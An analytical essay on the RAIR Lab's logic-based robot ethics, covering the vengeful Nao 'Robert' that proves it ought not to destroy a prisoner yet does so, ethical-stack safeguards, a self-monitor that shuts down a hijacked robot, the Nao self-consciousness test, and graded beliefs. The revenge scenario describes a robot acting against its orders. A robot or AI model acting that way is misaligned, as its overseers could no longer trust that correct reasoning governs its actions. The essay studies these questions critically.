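Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Rensselaer Professors Part of Team Funded To Teach Robots Right From Wrong* (2014) describes a demonstration planned for a conference in Chicago that May, in which one robot would give in to the temptation to take revenge and another would resist it. The US Office of Naval Research funded the project.

Bringsjord and Giancola reproduce the scenario in their slides. Robert is a Nao, a small humanoid robot. Enemy robots called sparkbots have driven into Robert and injured it, and it now wants to destroy any sparkbot it can. Its orders are to detain any sparkbot it meets. In Sequence 1, Robert immobilizes a sparkbot, proves that it ought not to destroy the prisoner, and destroys it anyway. In Sequence 2, a system for ethical reasoning controls Robert, and it resists the desire to destroy the prisoner.

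In this story, the logic yields the verdict that Robert ought not to destroy the prisoner. The researchers supplied the temptation by assuming that sparkbots can topple a Nao, that the collision left Robert with a lasting desire, and that desires range in strength from 1 (slight) to 5 (irresistible). Mei Si, a specialist in computational models of emotion, was to help express vengefulness in logic, but the paper leaves the link between duty and emotion for later. The demonstration therefore illustrates a kind of failure but is not evidence that robots would develop grudges by themselves.

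### The eight conditions

The paper defines an akratic action by eight conditions, first in English and then in DCEC\*. To apply them to Sequence 1, let r be Robert, r\* what Robert would call "I", and φ the statement that Robert has a sparkbot in custody. Keep stands for happens(action(r\*, keep), 2), meaning that Robert keeps holding the sparkbot unharmed at moment 2. Destroy stands for happens(action(r\*, destroy), 2). Robert reasons at moment 1, acts at moment 2 and looks back at moment 3.

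- **D1**: B(r, 1, O(r\*, 2, φ, Keep)). Robert believes that, given the custody, it ought to keep holding the sparkbot.
- **D2**: D(r, 1, holds(does(r\*, destroy), 2)). Robert desires to destroy the sparkbot.
- **D3**: Destroy → ¬Keep. If Robert destroys the sparkbot, it does not keep holding it unharmed.
- **D4**: K(r, 1, Destroy → ¬Keep). Robert knows this.
- **D5**: I(r, 2, Destroy) ∧ ¬I(r, 2, Keep). When the time comes, Robert's desire overrides its belief about its duty, so it intends to destroy the sparkbot and does not intend to keep it.
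- **D6**: Destroy. Robert destroys the sparkbot.
- **D7**: Γ ⊢ Destroy if Γ, the set of formulas describing the robot, includes the desire in D2, and Γ ⊬ Destroy if it doesn't. Robert acts because of its desire.
- **D8**: B(r, 3, O(r\*, 2, φ, Keep)). Afterwards, Robert believes that it ought to have kept holding the sparkbot.

The grammar lets agents desire only fluents, so D2 needs a new fluent, *does*, which holds exactly when the agent performs the act. D3 is redundant because it follows from D4 by the rule that whatever an agent knows is true.

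D5 is the weakest part of the translation, as the researchers acknowledge. They call the English condition "humbling" and say they despair of capturing the surge of raw emotion in a person who gives in. Their notion of overriding is "purely mechanical". In the formula, one intention is present and another is absent. The strength of the desire doesn't appear, so the formula is the same whether Robert's grudge is a 1 or a 5.

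D7 tests for a cause by deleting a premise, much as the double-effect test deletes a victim. The test in D7 works only if the modeller writes the desire in as a premise. In a model closer to the researchers' story, Γ instead contains Robert's collision and a rule that such collisions produce a desire for revenge. Deleting the desire then changes nothing, because Γ still proves it, so Robert no longer counts as akratic.

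The slides label D8 "Regret", but it requires only a belief. A robot that enjoyed its revenge but still remembered its orders would satisfy it. Thero's later definition leaves out what happens after the act, though Thero mentions that regret could be included because someone who never regrets the act may be vicious, in Aristotle's terms, rather than weak.

Jones fits the formulas poorly because no single highball is the forbidden act, and none of the eight conditions mentions his earnest desire *not* to drink so much. Thero's revision restores that desire, and the desire to do the wrong thing overrides it. In the 2014 version, the desire to do the wrong thing overrides a belief instead. DCEC\* can express both desires, but it has no rules for desire, so the modeller would have to decide which one overrides the other.

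### The rule against weakness

Suppose that at moment 2 Robert believes that the sparkbot is in custody, still believes that it ought to keep holding it, and really has this duty. R14, the rule that turns a recognized duty into an intention, then gives

K(r, 2, I(r\*, 2, Keep))

Whatever Robert knows is true, so Robert intends to keep holding the sparkbot, but according to D5 it doesn't. R14 puts a star on the agent that intends and D5 does not, but if Robert has an intention as itself, then surely Robert has that intention. R14, which the paper prints in full, has no exception for strong desires, so a consistent model of an akratic robot must lack one of the rule's three premises.

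If Robert doesn't believe that the sparkbot is in custody, it is ignorant, not weak-willed. If the duty isn't real, Robert can be akratic only about duties it wrongly thinks it has. That excludes the researchers' own case, since they hold that revenge really is wrong. Finally, Robert might stop believing in its duty at the moment of action. The formal conditions allow this, because D1 dates the belief to moment 1 and D8 dates it to moment 3. But a lapse of belief is Greek akrasia, and the paper was meant to model the Augustinian kind. In the 2017 version of DCEC, even the lapse is impossible, because R_B carries every belief forward.

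This puts the calculus close to Socrates and to the moral philosopher R. M. Hare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will*, Hare held that nobody can do one thing while believing in the fullest sense that he ought to do another.

The researchers respond with an engineering model and leave the rule unchanged. They treat a robot as a permanent substrate, like an operating system, on which engineers install modules. Each module has its own set of formulas, regardless of its internal workings, and a robot is akratic if the conditions for akrasia can be derived from all the sets together. Robert started out as a rescue robot with a self-defence module. His handlers later added a module for managing detainees, which had been "shown" to be free of problems. The researchers suggest that behaviour that looks akratic could be an unintended consequence of combining modules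 that are harmless separately.

As an invented example, suppose the self-defence module contains Robert's desire to destroy sparkbots and a rule that turns the desire into an intention, while the detainee module contains the duty to keep prisoners unharmed. A robot needs both modules for its intention to conflict with its duty, because without the detainee module it has no duty to its prisoners, and without the self-defence module it has no motive to harm them.

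But R14 also applies to the combined formulas, so this Robert intends both to keep the sparkbot and to destroy it. To satisfy D5, the modeller must add that Robert does not intend to keep it, which makes the model contradictory. Since everything follows from a contradiction, D1 to D6 and D8 hold automatically. D7 can still fail, because it requires that the destruction *not* follow once the desire is gone. But D7 concerns only the forbidden act, so Robert would count as weak-willed for failing to do something unrelated, such as singing, just as he would for failing to keep the sparkbot.

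### Davidson's puzzle

Donald Davidson described a similar clash in a 1970 essay, using three plausible principles that seem inconsistent. The first is that people who believe they are free to do either of two things, and who intentionally do one of them, do the one they want more. The second is that people want more whatever they judge to be better. The third is that akratic actions exist. In DCEC, R14 and R13 together derive an action from a recognized duty, so they play roughly the same role as Davidson's first two principles. The eight conditions describe the akratic actions that those rules exclude.

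Davidson kept all three principles by distinguishing two judgements. "All things considered, it is better to keep the prisoner" is relative to a body of reasons. "It is better to keep the prisoner" is unconditional, and only the second judgement is tied to wanting and acting. Weakness of will is therefore possible, though irrational, because a person can judge that one act is better in light of all the reasons without judging that it is better unconditionally.

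DCEC has a comparable step. O(r\*, 2, φ, Keep) is a duty relative to a condition, and if the agent believes the condition, R14 gives it an intention with no condition attached. For Davidson, a rational agent makes this kind of move, but a weak-willed one can fail to. R14 is a rule of inference, so no agent can fail to follow it. A Davidsonian model would instead treat R14 as a norm that agents can break.

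His definition is also broader, because it isn't limited to morality. An agent acts akratically by doing something intentionally while believing that an alternative is open and judging that alternative to be better. In one of Davidson's examples, a man in bed judges it better to stay there but gets up to brush his teeth because his feeling that he ought to is too strong. He acts against his better judgement out of a sense of duty, which is hard to reconcile with Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's description of akrasia as "succumbing to temptation to violate moral principles".

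The 2014 conditions omit Davidson's requirement that the agent believe an alternative to be open. If Robert's desire has strength 5, "irresistible", the robot seems to act under compulsion. Some philosophers think all akrasia is like this. As the encyclopedia article *Weakness of the Will* presents his argument, Gary Watson holds that the akratic agent must have been unable to resist, because choosing not to resist would mean changing one's judgement about what is best, and too little effort can't explain the failure either. The article replies with the example of Bob, a diner who judges that he should order the salad but orders the steak. Even if he was unable to order the salad, it doesn't follow that he had to order the steak, since he could have had the hamburger. Similarly, Robert might have been unable to keep guarding the sparkbot but still able to let it go.

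### Weak will or wrong priorities?

A modeller could resolve the clash with R14 by letting a strong enough desire block it, so that a duty produces an intention unless the agent has, say, a desire of strength 4 or more for something incompatible. Robert then chooses by comparing numbers, and the obvious objection is that he has bad priorities rather than a weak will. A program that ranks revenge above orders and takes revenge has done what its ranking requires. The ranking is its real judgement about what to do, and it stores the formula in D1 but ignores it.

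This is convincing for a program with a single ranking, but less so for a robot in which one component works out what ought to be done and another selects the movements, because the two can conflict. Human weakness may have a similar structure. In *Weakness of Will*, Haas (2014) draws on computational modelling and neuroscience to argue that people act against their better judgement when three known systems interact badly. If that is right, a mechanical explanation of Robert's behaviour doesn't rule out weakness of will. "Weak-willed" is a fair description if Robert's conclusion that it ought not to destroy the sparkbot normally governs its behaviour but fails to in this case. If the conclusion never has any influence, the word is only a metaphor.

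The researchers concede part of the objection by writing of "akratic-seeming" behaviour, but their practical worry doesn't depend on calling the robot akratic. If a robot can prove that an act is forbidden and does it anyway, testing its ethical reasoning would never reveal the fault, because the reasoning is correct. They warn that a single lapse by an autonomous military robot could affect the lives of millions.

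Some unethical robots don't fit the pattern. Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018) describes an experiment by Dieter Vanderelst in which one Nao robot helped another that stood in for a human. After a very simple change to its logic, the helper behaved competitively or aggressively instead. Nothing in the description suggests that the helper still judged that it ought to help, so D1 does not apply to it.

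### Stopping the act

In Sequence 2, Robert's ethical system has four layers and connects to the robot at the level of the operating system. The bottom layer does a fast, shallow check. If it finds that a case calls for ethical reasoning, it passes the case to a layer that looks for similar past decisions, then to DCEC\*, and finally to a version of DCEC\* with a richer conditional. This saves time, but the later layers receive only the cases that the bottom layer flags. If the bottom layer classifies the destruction of a sparkbot as routine self-defence, the later layers will never check whether it is wrong.

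Govindarajulu and Bringsjord later made the idea a general requirement in a 2015 chapter that the slides also reproduce. They argued that every robot operating system should contain an ethical substrate between the sensors and motors and the higher-level software, and that ideally it would also certify every change to the modules. For Robert, the check would have to happen when the handlers installed the detainee module. Approving a good combination of modules is harder than rejecting a bad one, because rejection requires only a proof that the combination leads to a forbidden act, while approval requires establishing that no such proof exists.

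A simulation by Bello and colleagues tests a different safeguard, one against outside compulsion. A virus makes a robot assault a wounded comrade whenever the robot forms the intention to help. This can happen in the model because an intention leads to action only if the robot's action system isn't busy with something else. The robot's own reasoning at first makes matters worse, because it concludes that it intended both to help and to harm. It perceives itself attacking and knows what attacks do, and under a background rule, anyone who acts with such knowledge intended the act.

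The researchers then add a rule about ownership. If an agent forms an intention as itself, perceives itself carrying it out and knows of no other cause, the result came from its own intention. They also add a monitor that shuts the robot down when it finds itself acting without a matching intention. In the revised simulation, the robot detects the hijacking and switches itself off. The researchers had outlined the proofs but not yet verified them by machine. The monitor wouldn't stop Robert from destroying the sparkbot, because Robert does intend to destroy it.

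## What did the Nao robot demonstrations show?

In 2015 the RAIR Lab tested whether a Nao could work out a fact about itself from the sound of its own voice. The researchers claimed that a robot reasoning in DCEC\* could pass a test of self-consciousness devised by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The press went further and reported the result as a step towards self-aware machines.

### Fezzes and tablets

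Floridi's *Consciousness, Agents and the Knowledge Game* (2005) starts from Fred Dretske's question of how you know you are not a zombie, meaning a being that behaves like a human but has no consciousness. Floridi answers with a game in which players have to work out what state they are in. They may not rely on introspection, because that would assume what the game is supposed to test.

The easiest version is an old logic puzzle. A guard has three red fezzes and two blue ones, and puts a red one on each of three prisoners, who can see the others' fezzes but not their own. The guard asks A the colour of his own fez, and A doesn't know. So B and C can't both be wearing blue, or A would have known that his was red. The guard then asks B, who doesn't know either. If C's fez were blue, B would have worked out from A's answer that his own was red, so C concludes that his fez is red. Any system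 that can draw inferences can solve this version, including three computers on a network.

In the hardest version, the guard has five tablets, three harmless and two that take away the power of speech. Player A swallows one, and the guard asks which kind it was. A can't tell, says something like "Heaven knows", and hears the words. Because A could speak, A concludes that the tablet was harmless and corrects the answer. This requires A to realize that the voice is A's own. Floridi holds that only a self-conscious player can realize this, while a zombie could hear A speaking without knowing that it is A.

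Floridi counts only the player who answers first. If all three took harmless tablets, the last to answer could count three voices, remember that there are three players, and conclude that nobody is dumb. That player wouldn't need to recognize any voice as its own.

The weak point is the assumption that nothing unconscious could recognize its own voice. During a speakerphone call, a phone subtracts its own loudspeaker's sound from what its microphone picks up so that the caller doesn't hear an echo, and nobody takes this for self-consciousness. Floridi could reply that the phone has no concept of itself. But then the test has to check for that concept, and a correct answer about the tablet doesn't show that the robot has it.

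### Three Naos

Bringsjord (2010), in *Meeting Floridi's challenge to artificial intelligence from the knowledge-game test for self-consciousness*, argued that logic-based AI could pass Floridi's test in the foreseeable future. In *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues describe running the test first in PAGI World, a two-dimensional simulation that the lab built on a game engine, and then with three Nao robots. In their version, the tester also demands a proof.

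The run with the physical robots went as follows:

1. The researchers connected the robots to a DCEC\* prover and gave them the rules of the game.
2. They tapped sensors on the robots' heads in place of giving them pills. Unknown to the robots, they had muted two of them.
3. They asked, "Which pill did you receive?" Each robot tried to prove that it had not taken a dumbing pill, and failed.
4. Each robot tried to say "I don't know", but only one was audible.
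5. That robot heard itself, added this to its formulas and tried again. It then said, "Sorry, I know now!" and announced that it had proved it was not given a dumbing pill.

### The proof

Bringsjord and colleagues call the speaking robot R3. Since R3 is also the name of an inference schema, call the robot r, and let r\* be what it would call "I". The pill comes at moment t2 and the first answer at t4. Two abbreviations help:

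- Dumbed stands for happens(action(r\*, ingestDumbPill), t2), "I took a dumbing pill at t2".
- Spoke stands for happens(action(r\*, S(r\*, t4, "I don't know")), t4), "I said 'I don't know' at t4".

The proof then takes four lines:

1. C(t4, Dumbed → ¬Spoke). This applies a rule of the game, which is common knowledge: a robot that takes a dumbing pill says nothing from then on.
2. K(r, t4, Dumbed → ¬Spoke). From line 1, by the schema R3.
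3. K(r, t4, Spoke). Premise, added after the robot has spoken.
4. K(r, t4, ¬Dumbed). From lines 2 and 3, by a rule that if an agent knows "if p, then not q" and knows q, it knows that p is false.

On the first attempt, line 3 is missing, so the proof stops at line 2. The robot gets line 3 when it hears its own voice. This line is knowledge de se, because the robot knows "I spoke" and not only that somebody spoke or that a robot called R3 spoke. By rule R2, it also believes "I spoke".

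The published query doesn't quite match this conclusion. The query is whether the robot knows that *R3* did not take a dumbing pill, while in line 4 the robot knows "*I* did not". Getting from one to the other requires the further premise that the robot knows it is R3. The hospital robot that had read the roster lacked this kind of knowledge when it didn't realize that it was unit 7. Bringsjord and colleagues list as a theorem of DCEC\* that an agent's first-person belief about itself doesn't let one prove the same thing about any named individual. They report that their prover verified the proof, so the program must have had the extra premise or treated the names as interchangeable. In the second case, the star made no difference in the demonstration. Using r\* in the query instead of R3 would fix the problem and be closer to what "you" means in the question.

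The dates are also odd, because line 4 has the robot knowing at t4 that it wasn't given a dumbing pill, and t4 is when it says that it doesn't know. So according to the calculus, its "I don't know" was false when it said it. Dating the robot's knowledge that it spoke to a moment after t4, and asking what it knows then, would avoid this.

### What the robot was told

Most of what a spectator saw did not come from the prover.

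| Part of the performance | Source |
|---|---|
| Rules of the game | The researchers wrote them as formulas. |
| Understanding the question | Language software turned the English into a query. |
| "I don't know" | The program says this when the search for a proof fails. |
| Knowing "I spoke" | The program adds this formula after the robot speaks. |
| Knowing "I was not given a dumbing pill" | The prover derived it. |

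The language software parsed the question and matched its verbs to the operators of DCEC\* by similarity of meaning. It also relied on two assumptions written for this demonstration: that a robot that receives a pill swallows it, and that the tester wants to know what the robot knows when it speaks. Bringsjord and colleagues write that they chose the form of the rule behind line 4 to make inference easier in this example.

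The important entry is "I spoke". In Floridi's game, recognizing one's own voice distinguishes a self-conscious player from a zombie, but the robot received that knowledge as a ready-made formula. Bringsjord and colleagues explain that the formula stands in for a complex perceptual process, which they did not set out to model. DCEC has a perception operator, but the version of the prover they used doesn't support it.

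In the simulation, the program could just add the formula. The physical robots had to detect whether they had actually spoken, because the muted Naos also tried to say "I don't know". A program that recorded "I spoke" whenever it sent the command to speak would have given the muted robots a false proof. So would a program that only listened for the words, since the muted robots could hear the third Nao say them, presumably in the same synthetic voice. A muted robot couldn't announce such a mistake aloud, so checking for it would mean looking at the robot's stored formulas. The paper doesn't report these formulas or explain how a Nao tells its own voice from another's.

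Brody, Barham and colleagues (2016) work on this missing part in *Reasoning with Grounded Self-Symbols for Human-Robot Interaction*. They want a robot's symbol for itself to depend on its own actions, and they borrow the neuroscience idea of an efference copy, a copy of an outgoing muscle command that the brain uses to distinguish the effects of its own movements from outside events. A Nao built this way could compare what it had tried to say, and when, with what its microphone picked up.

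### Cogito and the mirror

An earlier robot from the lab, Cogito, took the mirror test, in which psychologists secretly mark an animal's face and watch whether it reaches for its face when it sees its reflection. Floridi notes that chimpanzees, orangutans and bottlenose dolphins pass, although they can't play his game.

In the simulation that Bringsjord and colleagues describe, Cogito reasons as follows:

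1. I waved left and then right, and the other agent did the same at the same moments. Anyone who copies me twice at the same time is my reflection, so I know that this is my reflection.
2. My reflection has a red splotch on its head, so I believe that I have one.
3. I intend not to have a splotch, and I know that wiping my forehead removes it.
4. So I intend to wipe my forehead.

Self-recognition again rests on a premise that the researchers wrote, here the rule about copying. That rule is wrong whenever two identical robots run the same program side by side. It would imply that each robot knows the other is its reflection. Since whatever an agent knows in DCEC\* is true, it would also follow, falsely, that each robot is the other's reflection.

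The formula labelled "I do not want the splotch" also contains a small error. It includes the condition that Cogito believes at every moment that it has no splotch, so after step 2 Cogito believes both that it has one and that it doesn't. Limiting the belief that it has no splotch to the time before the robot looks in the mirror would remove the contradiction.

Cogito's reasoning, unlike the pill proof, ends in an action that an observer can check. Others have since tried different ways to produce the same behaviour. In *Robot passes the mirror test by inner speech*, Pipitone and Chella (2021) have a robot talk to itself about what it perceives and infer from this whether the robot in the mirror is itself. They contrast this with the usual method, which matches the robot's movements against what it sees.

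### Self-aware robots in the news

Business Insider (2015) reported that a robot had displayed "a level of self-awareness" and met Floridi's challenge. The Christian Science Monitor's *Experimental robot shows signs of self-awareness* explained that the robot has to know it has a self. Gizmodo's *This Robot Just Passed a Rudimentary Self-awareness Test* was more careful, saying that no true self-awareness was involved.

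According to the researchers' paper, Bringsjord doesn't believe that any of the robots are self-conscious, because he thinks true self-consciousness requires felt experience, which no machine can have. Some of his co-authors may disagree. The group works in what it calls Psychometric AI, which replaces questions like "Can robots be self-conscious?" with "Can robots pass this test for self-consciousness?" Bringsjord told Vice that the robots had "a logical and a mathematical correlate to self-consciousness". Still, the phrase "Real Robots" in the paper's title probably encouraged the headlines.

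The disclaimer is hard to reconcile with Floridi's view of his test. Floridi holds that winning is sufficient for self-consciousness, though not necessary, much as passing a driving test shows that someone can drive. If he is right and Bringsjord is right about machines, no machine can win. So either the Naos didn't really win, or winning doesn't prove self-consciousness. There is a good case for both. The game requires players to discover a fact that the robots were told, and the phone example suggests that a machine could discover it without being conscious.

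Floridi had already replied to Bringsjord's argument that AI could pass in *The Philosophy of Information* (2010). He said his game was meant to show how a conscious person can know that they are conscious, not to challenge AI, and he readily conceded that a machine might win it. He and Bringsjord agreed that AI could build at most zombies with the computer science of the time.

Researchers at Utrecht University objected to the news reports. REINS's *Did three Nao robots pass a test for artificial consciousness?* calls the claim of self-consciousness a "gross exaggeration". It argues that the robots solved a version of the wise-man puzzle, which needs only simple patterns of reasoning and a memory of what one has said. It adds that self-observation may be necessary for self-consciousness but isn't sufficient, and that remembering one's own words is hardly the relevant kind of self-observation.

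Bringsjord would accept that the robots aren't self-conscious, so the remaining disagreement is whether the demonstration captured even part of the structure of self-consciousness. The four-line proof favours Utrecht because it is simpler than the wise-man puzzle. In that puzzle, C has to reason about what A and B would have known, while r never has to think about the other robots' minds. The RAIR Lab itself describes the robots' reasoning as "a relatively simple reasoning process".

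### One run

The demonstration shows that the lab could connect language software, a prover and a speaking robot well enough to complete the exchange. It is also good evidence that the conclusion follows from the premises the program had, although one is missing from the printed premises. The paper doesn't report the number of attempts or any failures, but Bringsjord told Vice that the Naos sometimes went wrong even when the code was correct, for reasons the team couldn't always explain.

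Floridi had written five years earlier that passing a test means passing it "regularly and consistently", not only in a favourable setting. Someone who can only recite a text they have memorized can't read. In his 2005 paper, he similarly argued that programming a machine with the answer to one particular question wins a single game, not the type of game.

A few variations would say much more than a repeat of the same run:

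- Play a recording of a muted robot's voice saying "I don't know". A robot that recognizes its own speech should not conclude that it spoke.
- Give all three robots placebos, so that each has to pick out its own voice from three.
- Replace the dumbing pills with pills that paralyse the arms, and have the robots answer by raising an arm. Floridi says that the game works equally well this way. A robot that understands the game should need only the new rules.

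Tests of language models face a related difficulty. Models trained on human writing about consciousness may describe it convincingly without having any, as *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) explains. The Naos couldn't have learned what to say from such text, but their programmers gave them the relevant knowledge directly. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) tests models with a game in which they should do well only by using an internal signal of their own confidence, without asking them to report it. An equivalent test for a Nao would make success depend on whether it can tell that it is the one speaking.

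### From "I" to "I ought"

Bringsjord and colleagues chose this test because they think a robot has to pass something like it to count as morally competent. If a gunman forces you to steal a candy bar, the gunman is to blame, and they argue that this judgement presupposes self-consciousness. But they say they haven't yet worked out systematically what de se formulas contribute to moral decisions.

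The simulation by Bello and colleagues, in which a robot notices that a virus is controlling it, is the lab's most direct attempt to connect the two. They set aside the old dispute about free will and determinism and rely on research by Andrew Monroe and colleagues, who found that people judge a choice to be free when it is intentional, fits the agent's desires and is not constrained. Acting intentionally also requires knowing what one is doing. They give the example of Ben, who intends to call his mother, remembers that he needs to call his sister instead, and dials his mother by mistake. He ends up calling his mother, as he first intended, but he does not do so intentionally.

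Ben's case is a problem for the simulation's ownership rule, which a robot uses to tell its own acts from a hijacker's. When Ben's mother answers, he has formed the intention to call her, perceives that he is calling her and may know of no other cause. If he knows of none, the rule attributes the call to his intention, because it doesn't require that he still had that intention when he dialled.

The rule also presupposes that the robot can recognize its own actions, the ability the pill test was supposed to establish. Bello and colleagues assume for simplicity that every agent perceives everything that happens. Under that assumption, the Naos would have perceived which pills they were taking and would have had nothing to work out.

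Another demonstration, in PAGI World, gives a robot conflicting duties. It has to give health packs to injured soldiers, but there are two soldiers and only one pack. The RAIR Lab built the demonstration in response to an experiment by Alan Winfield and colleagues, in which a robot with a very simple ethical rule couldn't decide which of two people to save and let both die. The lab's robot recognizes the dilemma and looks for a creative solution, such as dividing the pack. If it finds none, it forces itself to choose. DCEC\* has no schema for choosing between duties, and R14 would give the robot an intention to fulfil each of them, so the choice presumably comes from the program around the prover.

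The lab's general design for such robots is the "ethical stack", the four layers of increasingly powerful reasoning that held back the vengeful Nao. According to a description that Bringsjord and Giancola reproduce, the stack takes its information from DIARC, a robot control system from Matthias Scheutz's group at Tufts University, and sends its answer back to DIARC. The bottom layer follows the design of UIMA, the software framework behind IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, and holds information in forms that a computer can process quickly but that can't express much.

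The lab wants such a system to sit beneath the robot's other software. In *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015) argue that ethical control at any other level would be "dangerously brittle". Placing it there protects against faulty or added modules, but not against faulty perception. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* points out that even a perfect ethical reasoner depends on the robot to turn what it senses into the right moral facts. If a robot with only one health pack mistakes a sleeping soldier for an injured one, it may wrongly conclude that it faces a dilemma and cut the pack in half to resolve it.

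## How does the calculus handle uncertain and conflicting beliefs?

DCEC has no way to express that a robot is only fairly sure a soldier is injured. An agent either believes something or doesn't, and whatever it perceives is true. Conflicting beliefs are a bigger problem. If one chart leads a robot to believe that a patient is allergic to penicillin and another leads it to believe that the patient is not, the robot will believe every statement, because the rule R_B makes agents believe whatever is provable from their beliefs. Members of the RAIR Lab have responded by grading beliefs by strength and by writing a program that weighs conflicting arguments.

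### Five strengths of belief

Roderick Chisholm, whose stories of neglected duty cause trouble for standard deontic logic, also graded beliefs by how reasonable it is to hold them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *Strength Factors*, turn Chisholm's scale into a formal system. An agent can believe φ, believe ¬φ, or withhold judgement, which means believing neither. A superscript on B gives the strength of a belief:

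- **B¹, acceptable**: withholding judgement is not more reasonable than believing φ.
- **B², some presumption in favour**: believing φ is more reasonable than believing ¬φ.
- **B³, beyond reasonable doubt**: believing φ is more reasonable than withholding judgement.
- **B⁴, evident**: φ is beyond reasonable doubt, and the agent is certain of anything that is more reasonable to believe than φ.
- **B⁵, certain**: φ is beyond reasonable doubt, and nothing is more reasonable to believe.

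Chisholm left "more reasonable" undefined, but a program needs a definition. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord supply one with three clauses:

1. If both statements have probabilities, the more probable one is more reasonable.
2. If at least one has no probability but the agent's background knowledge proves both, the one with the cheaper proof is more reasonable. The cost could be the proof's length or the time it takes to find.
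3. If at least one has no probability and at least one has no proof, the more reasonable statement is the one that requires the smaller change to the background knowledge. A change can add formulas and remove them, but the result must be consistent.

The last two clauses are for statements such as "I believe that Jack believes it is raining", which are hard to give a number.

In one example, a detective investigating a murder is certain that either Alice or Bob is the killer, that whoever owned the gun at moment 3 did it, and that Alice owned the gun at moment 0. To prove that Alice did it, the detective only has to assume that the gun didn't change hands. To prove that Bob did it, the detective has to assume an event, such as a sale, that made Bob the owner. The first assumption changes the detective's beliefs less, so there is some presumption that Alice is the killer. If the detective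 is certain that the gun didn't change hands, Alice's guilt follows without any added assumption, and the strength of that conclusion rises to 3.

The third clause also ranks statements that the agent knows to be false. After a dry week, "it rained last week" and "the moon is made of cheese" both have a probability of 0, but accepting that it rained requires a smaller change to what we know. This clause measures how far-fetched a supposition is, while the connective ↪ tests what would follow from it. As printed, the first clause would rank the two statements equally, because both have probabilities. The third clause must apply instead when both probabilities are 0.

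Govindarajulu and Bringsjord leave the probabilities, the cost of a proof and the size of a change for later work. They also require "more reasonable" to be transitive, but the three clauses don't guarantee this. Suppose φ is more probable than ψ, and χ has no probability. If ψ requires a smaller change than χ, and χ a smaller change than φ, then φ is more reasonable than ψ, ψ is more reasonable than χ, and χ is more reasonable than φ.

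Agents form beliefs by two rules. An agent that perceives something is certain of it from the next moment on, although here, unlike in DCEC, the belief can be false. An agent may also draw a conclusion from several beliefs, but only if their strengths differ by at most 2, and the conclusion is as strong as the weakest of them.

### A trillion tickets

The limit of 2 is there to solve the lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg described in 1961. A fair lottery has 1,000,000,000,000 tickets, and exactly one will win. With ungraded beliefs, a rational agent can reason as follows:

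1. Some ticket will win, because the rules say so.
2. Ticket 1 will lose, because its chance of winning is one in a trillion. The same is true of every other ticket.
3. So ticket 1 will lose, and ticket 2 will lose, and so on for all of them.
4. So no ticket will win.

Lines 1 and 4 contradict each other, and by R_B the agent then believes everything.

The agent is certain that some ticket will win, so that belief has strength 5. Ticket 1 is more likely to lose than to win, so the belief that it will lose has strength 2. Under the weakest-link rule, the belief that no ticket will win also has strength 2. The two contradictory beliefs differ in strength by 3, so the agent may not combine them. It still holds both, but nothing else follows from them.

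This solution conflicts with a theorem in the same paper, by which an agent that believes something at one strength also believes it at every lower strength. The agent is certain that some ticket will win, so it also believes this at strength 2. It can combine this belief with its strength-2 belief that no ticket will win, and from the contradiction it can again derive any statement.

One could repair this by counting only the highest strength at which the agent holds each belief, but then the limit also blocks ordinary reasoning. Suppose a robot is certain (strength 5) that nobody who takes warfarin should be given aspirin, and holds with some presumption (strength 2) that a patient takes warfarin. These strengths are too far apart for the robot to infer even a presumption against giving this patient aspirin. The limit also blocks the published inference that no ticket will win, which needs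 the certain premise that there are no other tickets.

The solution also depends on giving a belief with odds of a trillion to one in its favor only strength 2, the same as the belief that a coin with a 51% chance of heads will land heads. Most people would say that ticket 1 will lose beyond reasonable doubt. That would give the belief strength 3, and since 5 and 3 differ by only 2, the contradiction would return.

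The deeper problem is that the weakest-link rule ignores how small doubts add up. In a lottery with three tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 2/3 chance of losing, so "ticket 1 will lose" and "ticket 2 will lose" both have strength 2. The rule then gives strength 2 to "tickets 1 and 2 will both lose", but the probability of that is 1/3. By the first clause, the negation of this belief is more reasonable, so the definition of strength 2 rules out the belief that the rule produces.

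### Four reports about a building

*Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) applies strengths of belief to conflicting reports. A military squad suspects that terrorists are planning an attack in an old hospital building, but there may be civilians inside. Destroying the building must satisfy the doctrine of double effect, and it is unclear whether it meets condition F2, which requires the good to sufficiently outweigh the harm. A program called the adjudicator collects reports from the squad's devices and decides how strongly to believe that F2 fails.

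| Moment | New report | Devices that say F2 fails / withhold judgement / say F2 holds | Strength of "F2 fails" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A high-altitude drone detects nobody and concludes that the building is empty. | 1 / 0 / 0 | 3 |
| 2 | A low-altitude drone has a bug and reports a person both inside and not inside. | 1 / 1 / 0 | 2 |
| 3 | A radar that sees through walls detects two people who seem to be assembling a weapon. | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 |
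| 4 | The repaired low-altitude drone sees that they are civilians and that the "weapon" is a car engine. | 2 / 0 / 1 | 3 |

The adjudicator concludes that the doctrine does not permit destroying the building. ShadowProver took 3.52, 3.82, 2.88 and 2.87 seconds to reason about the four reports, or roughly 13 seconds in total.

The four strengths come from counting devices. A statement has strength 1 if some device believes it, strength 2 if more devices believe it than deny it, strength 3 if more devices also believe it than withhold judgement, and strength 4 if all devices agree on it. The printed definitions don't produce the table because they swap strengths 2 and 3 and replace the count with a condition under which one believing device offsets any number of opposing ones.

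Counting gives the right verdict, but for a poor reason. Both drones report that F2 fails, but the first drone's report is based on the belief that the building is empty, which the other two devices have shown to be false. Without its vote, the count is one against one, and the strength falls from 3 to 1.

The drone with the bug has contradictory beliefs, which strengths were supposed to handle. Bringsjord and colleagues treat the drone as withholding judgement, but their calculus still includes R_B. A drone that believes somebody is both inside and not inside therefore believes everything, including that F2 holds and that F2 fails. To prevent this, the modeller has to keep the adjudicator from applying R_B to the drone's beliefs.

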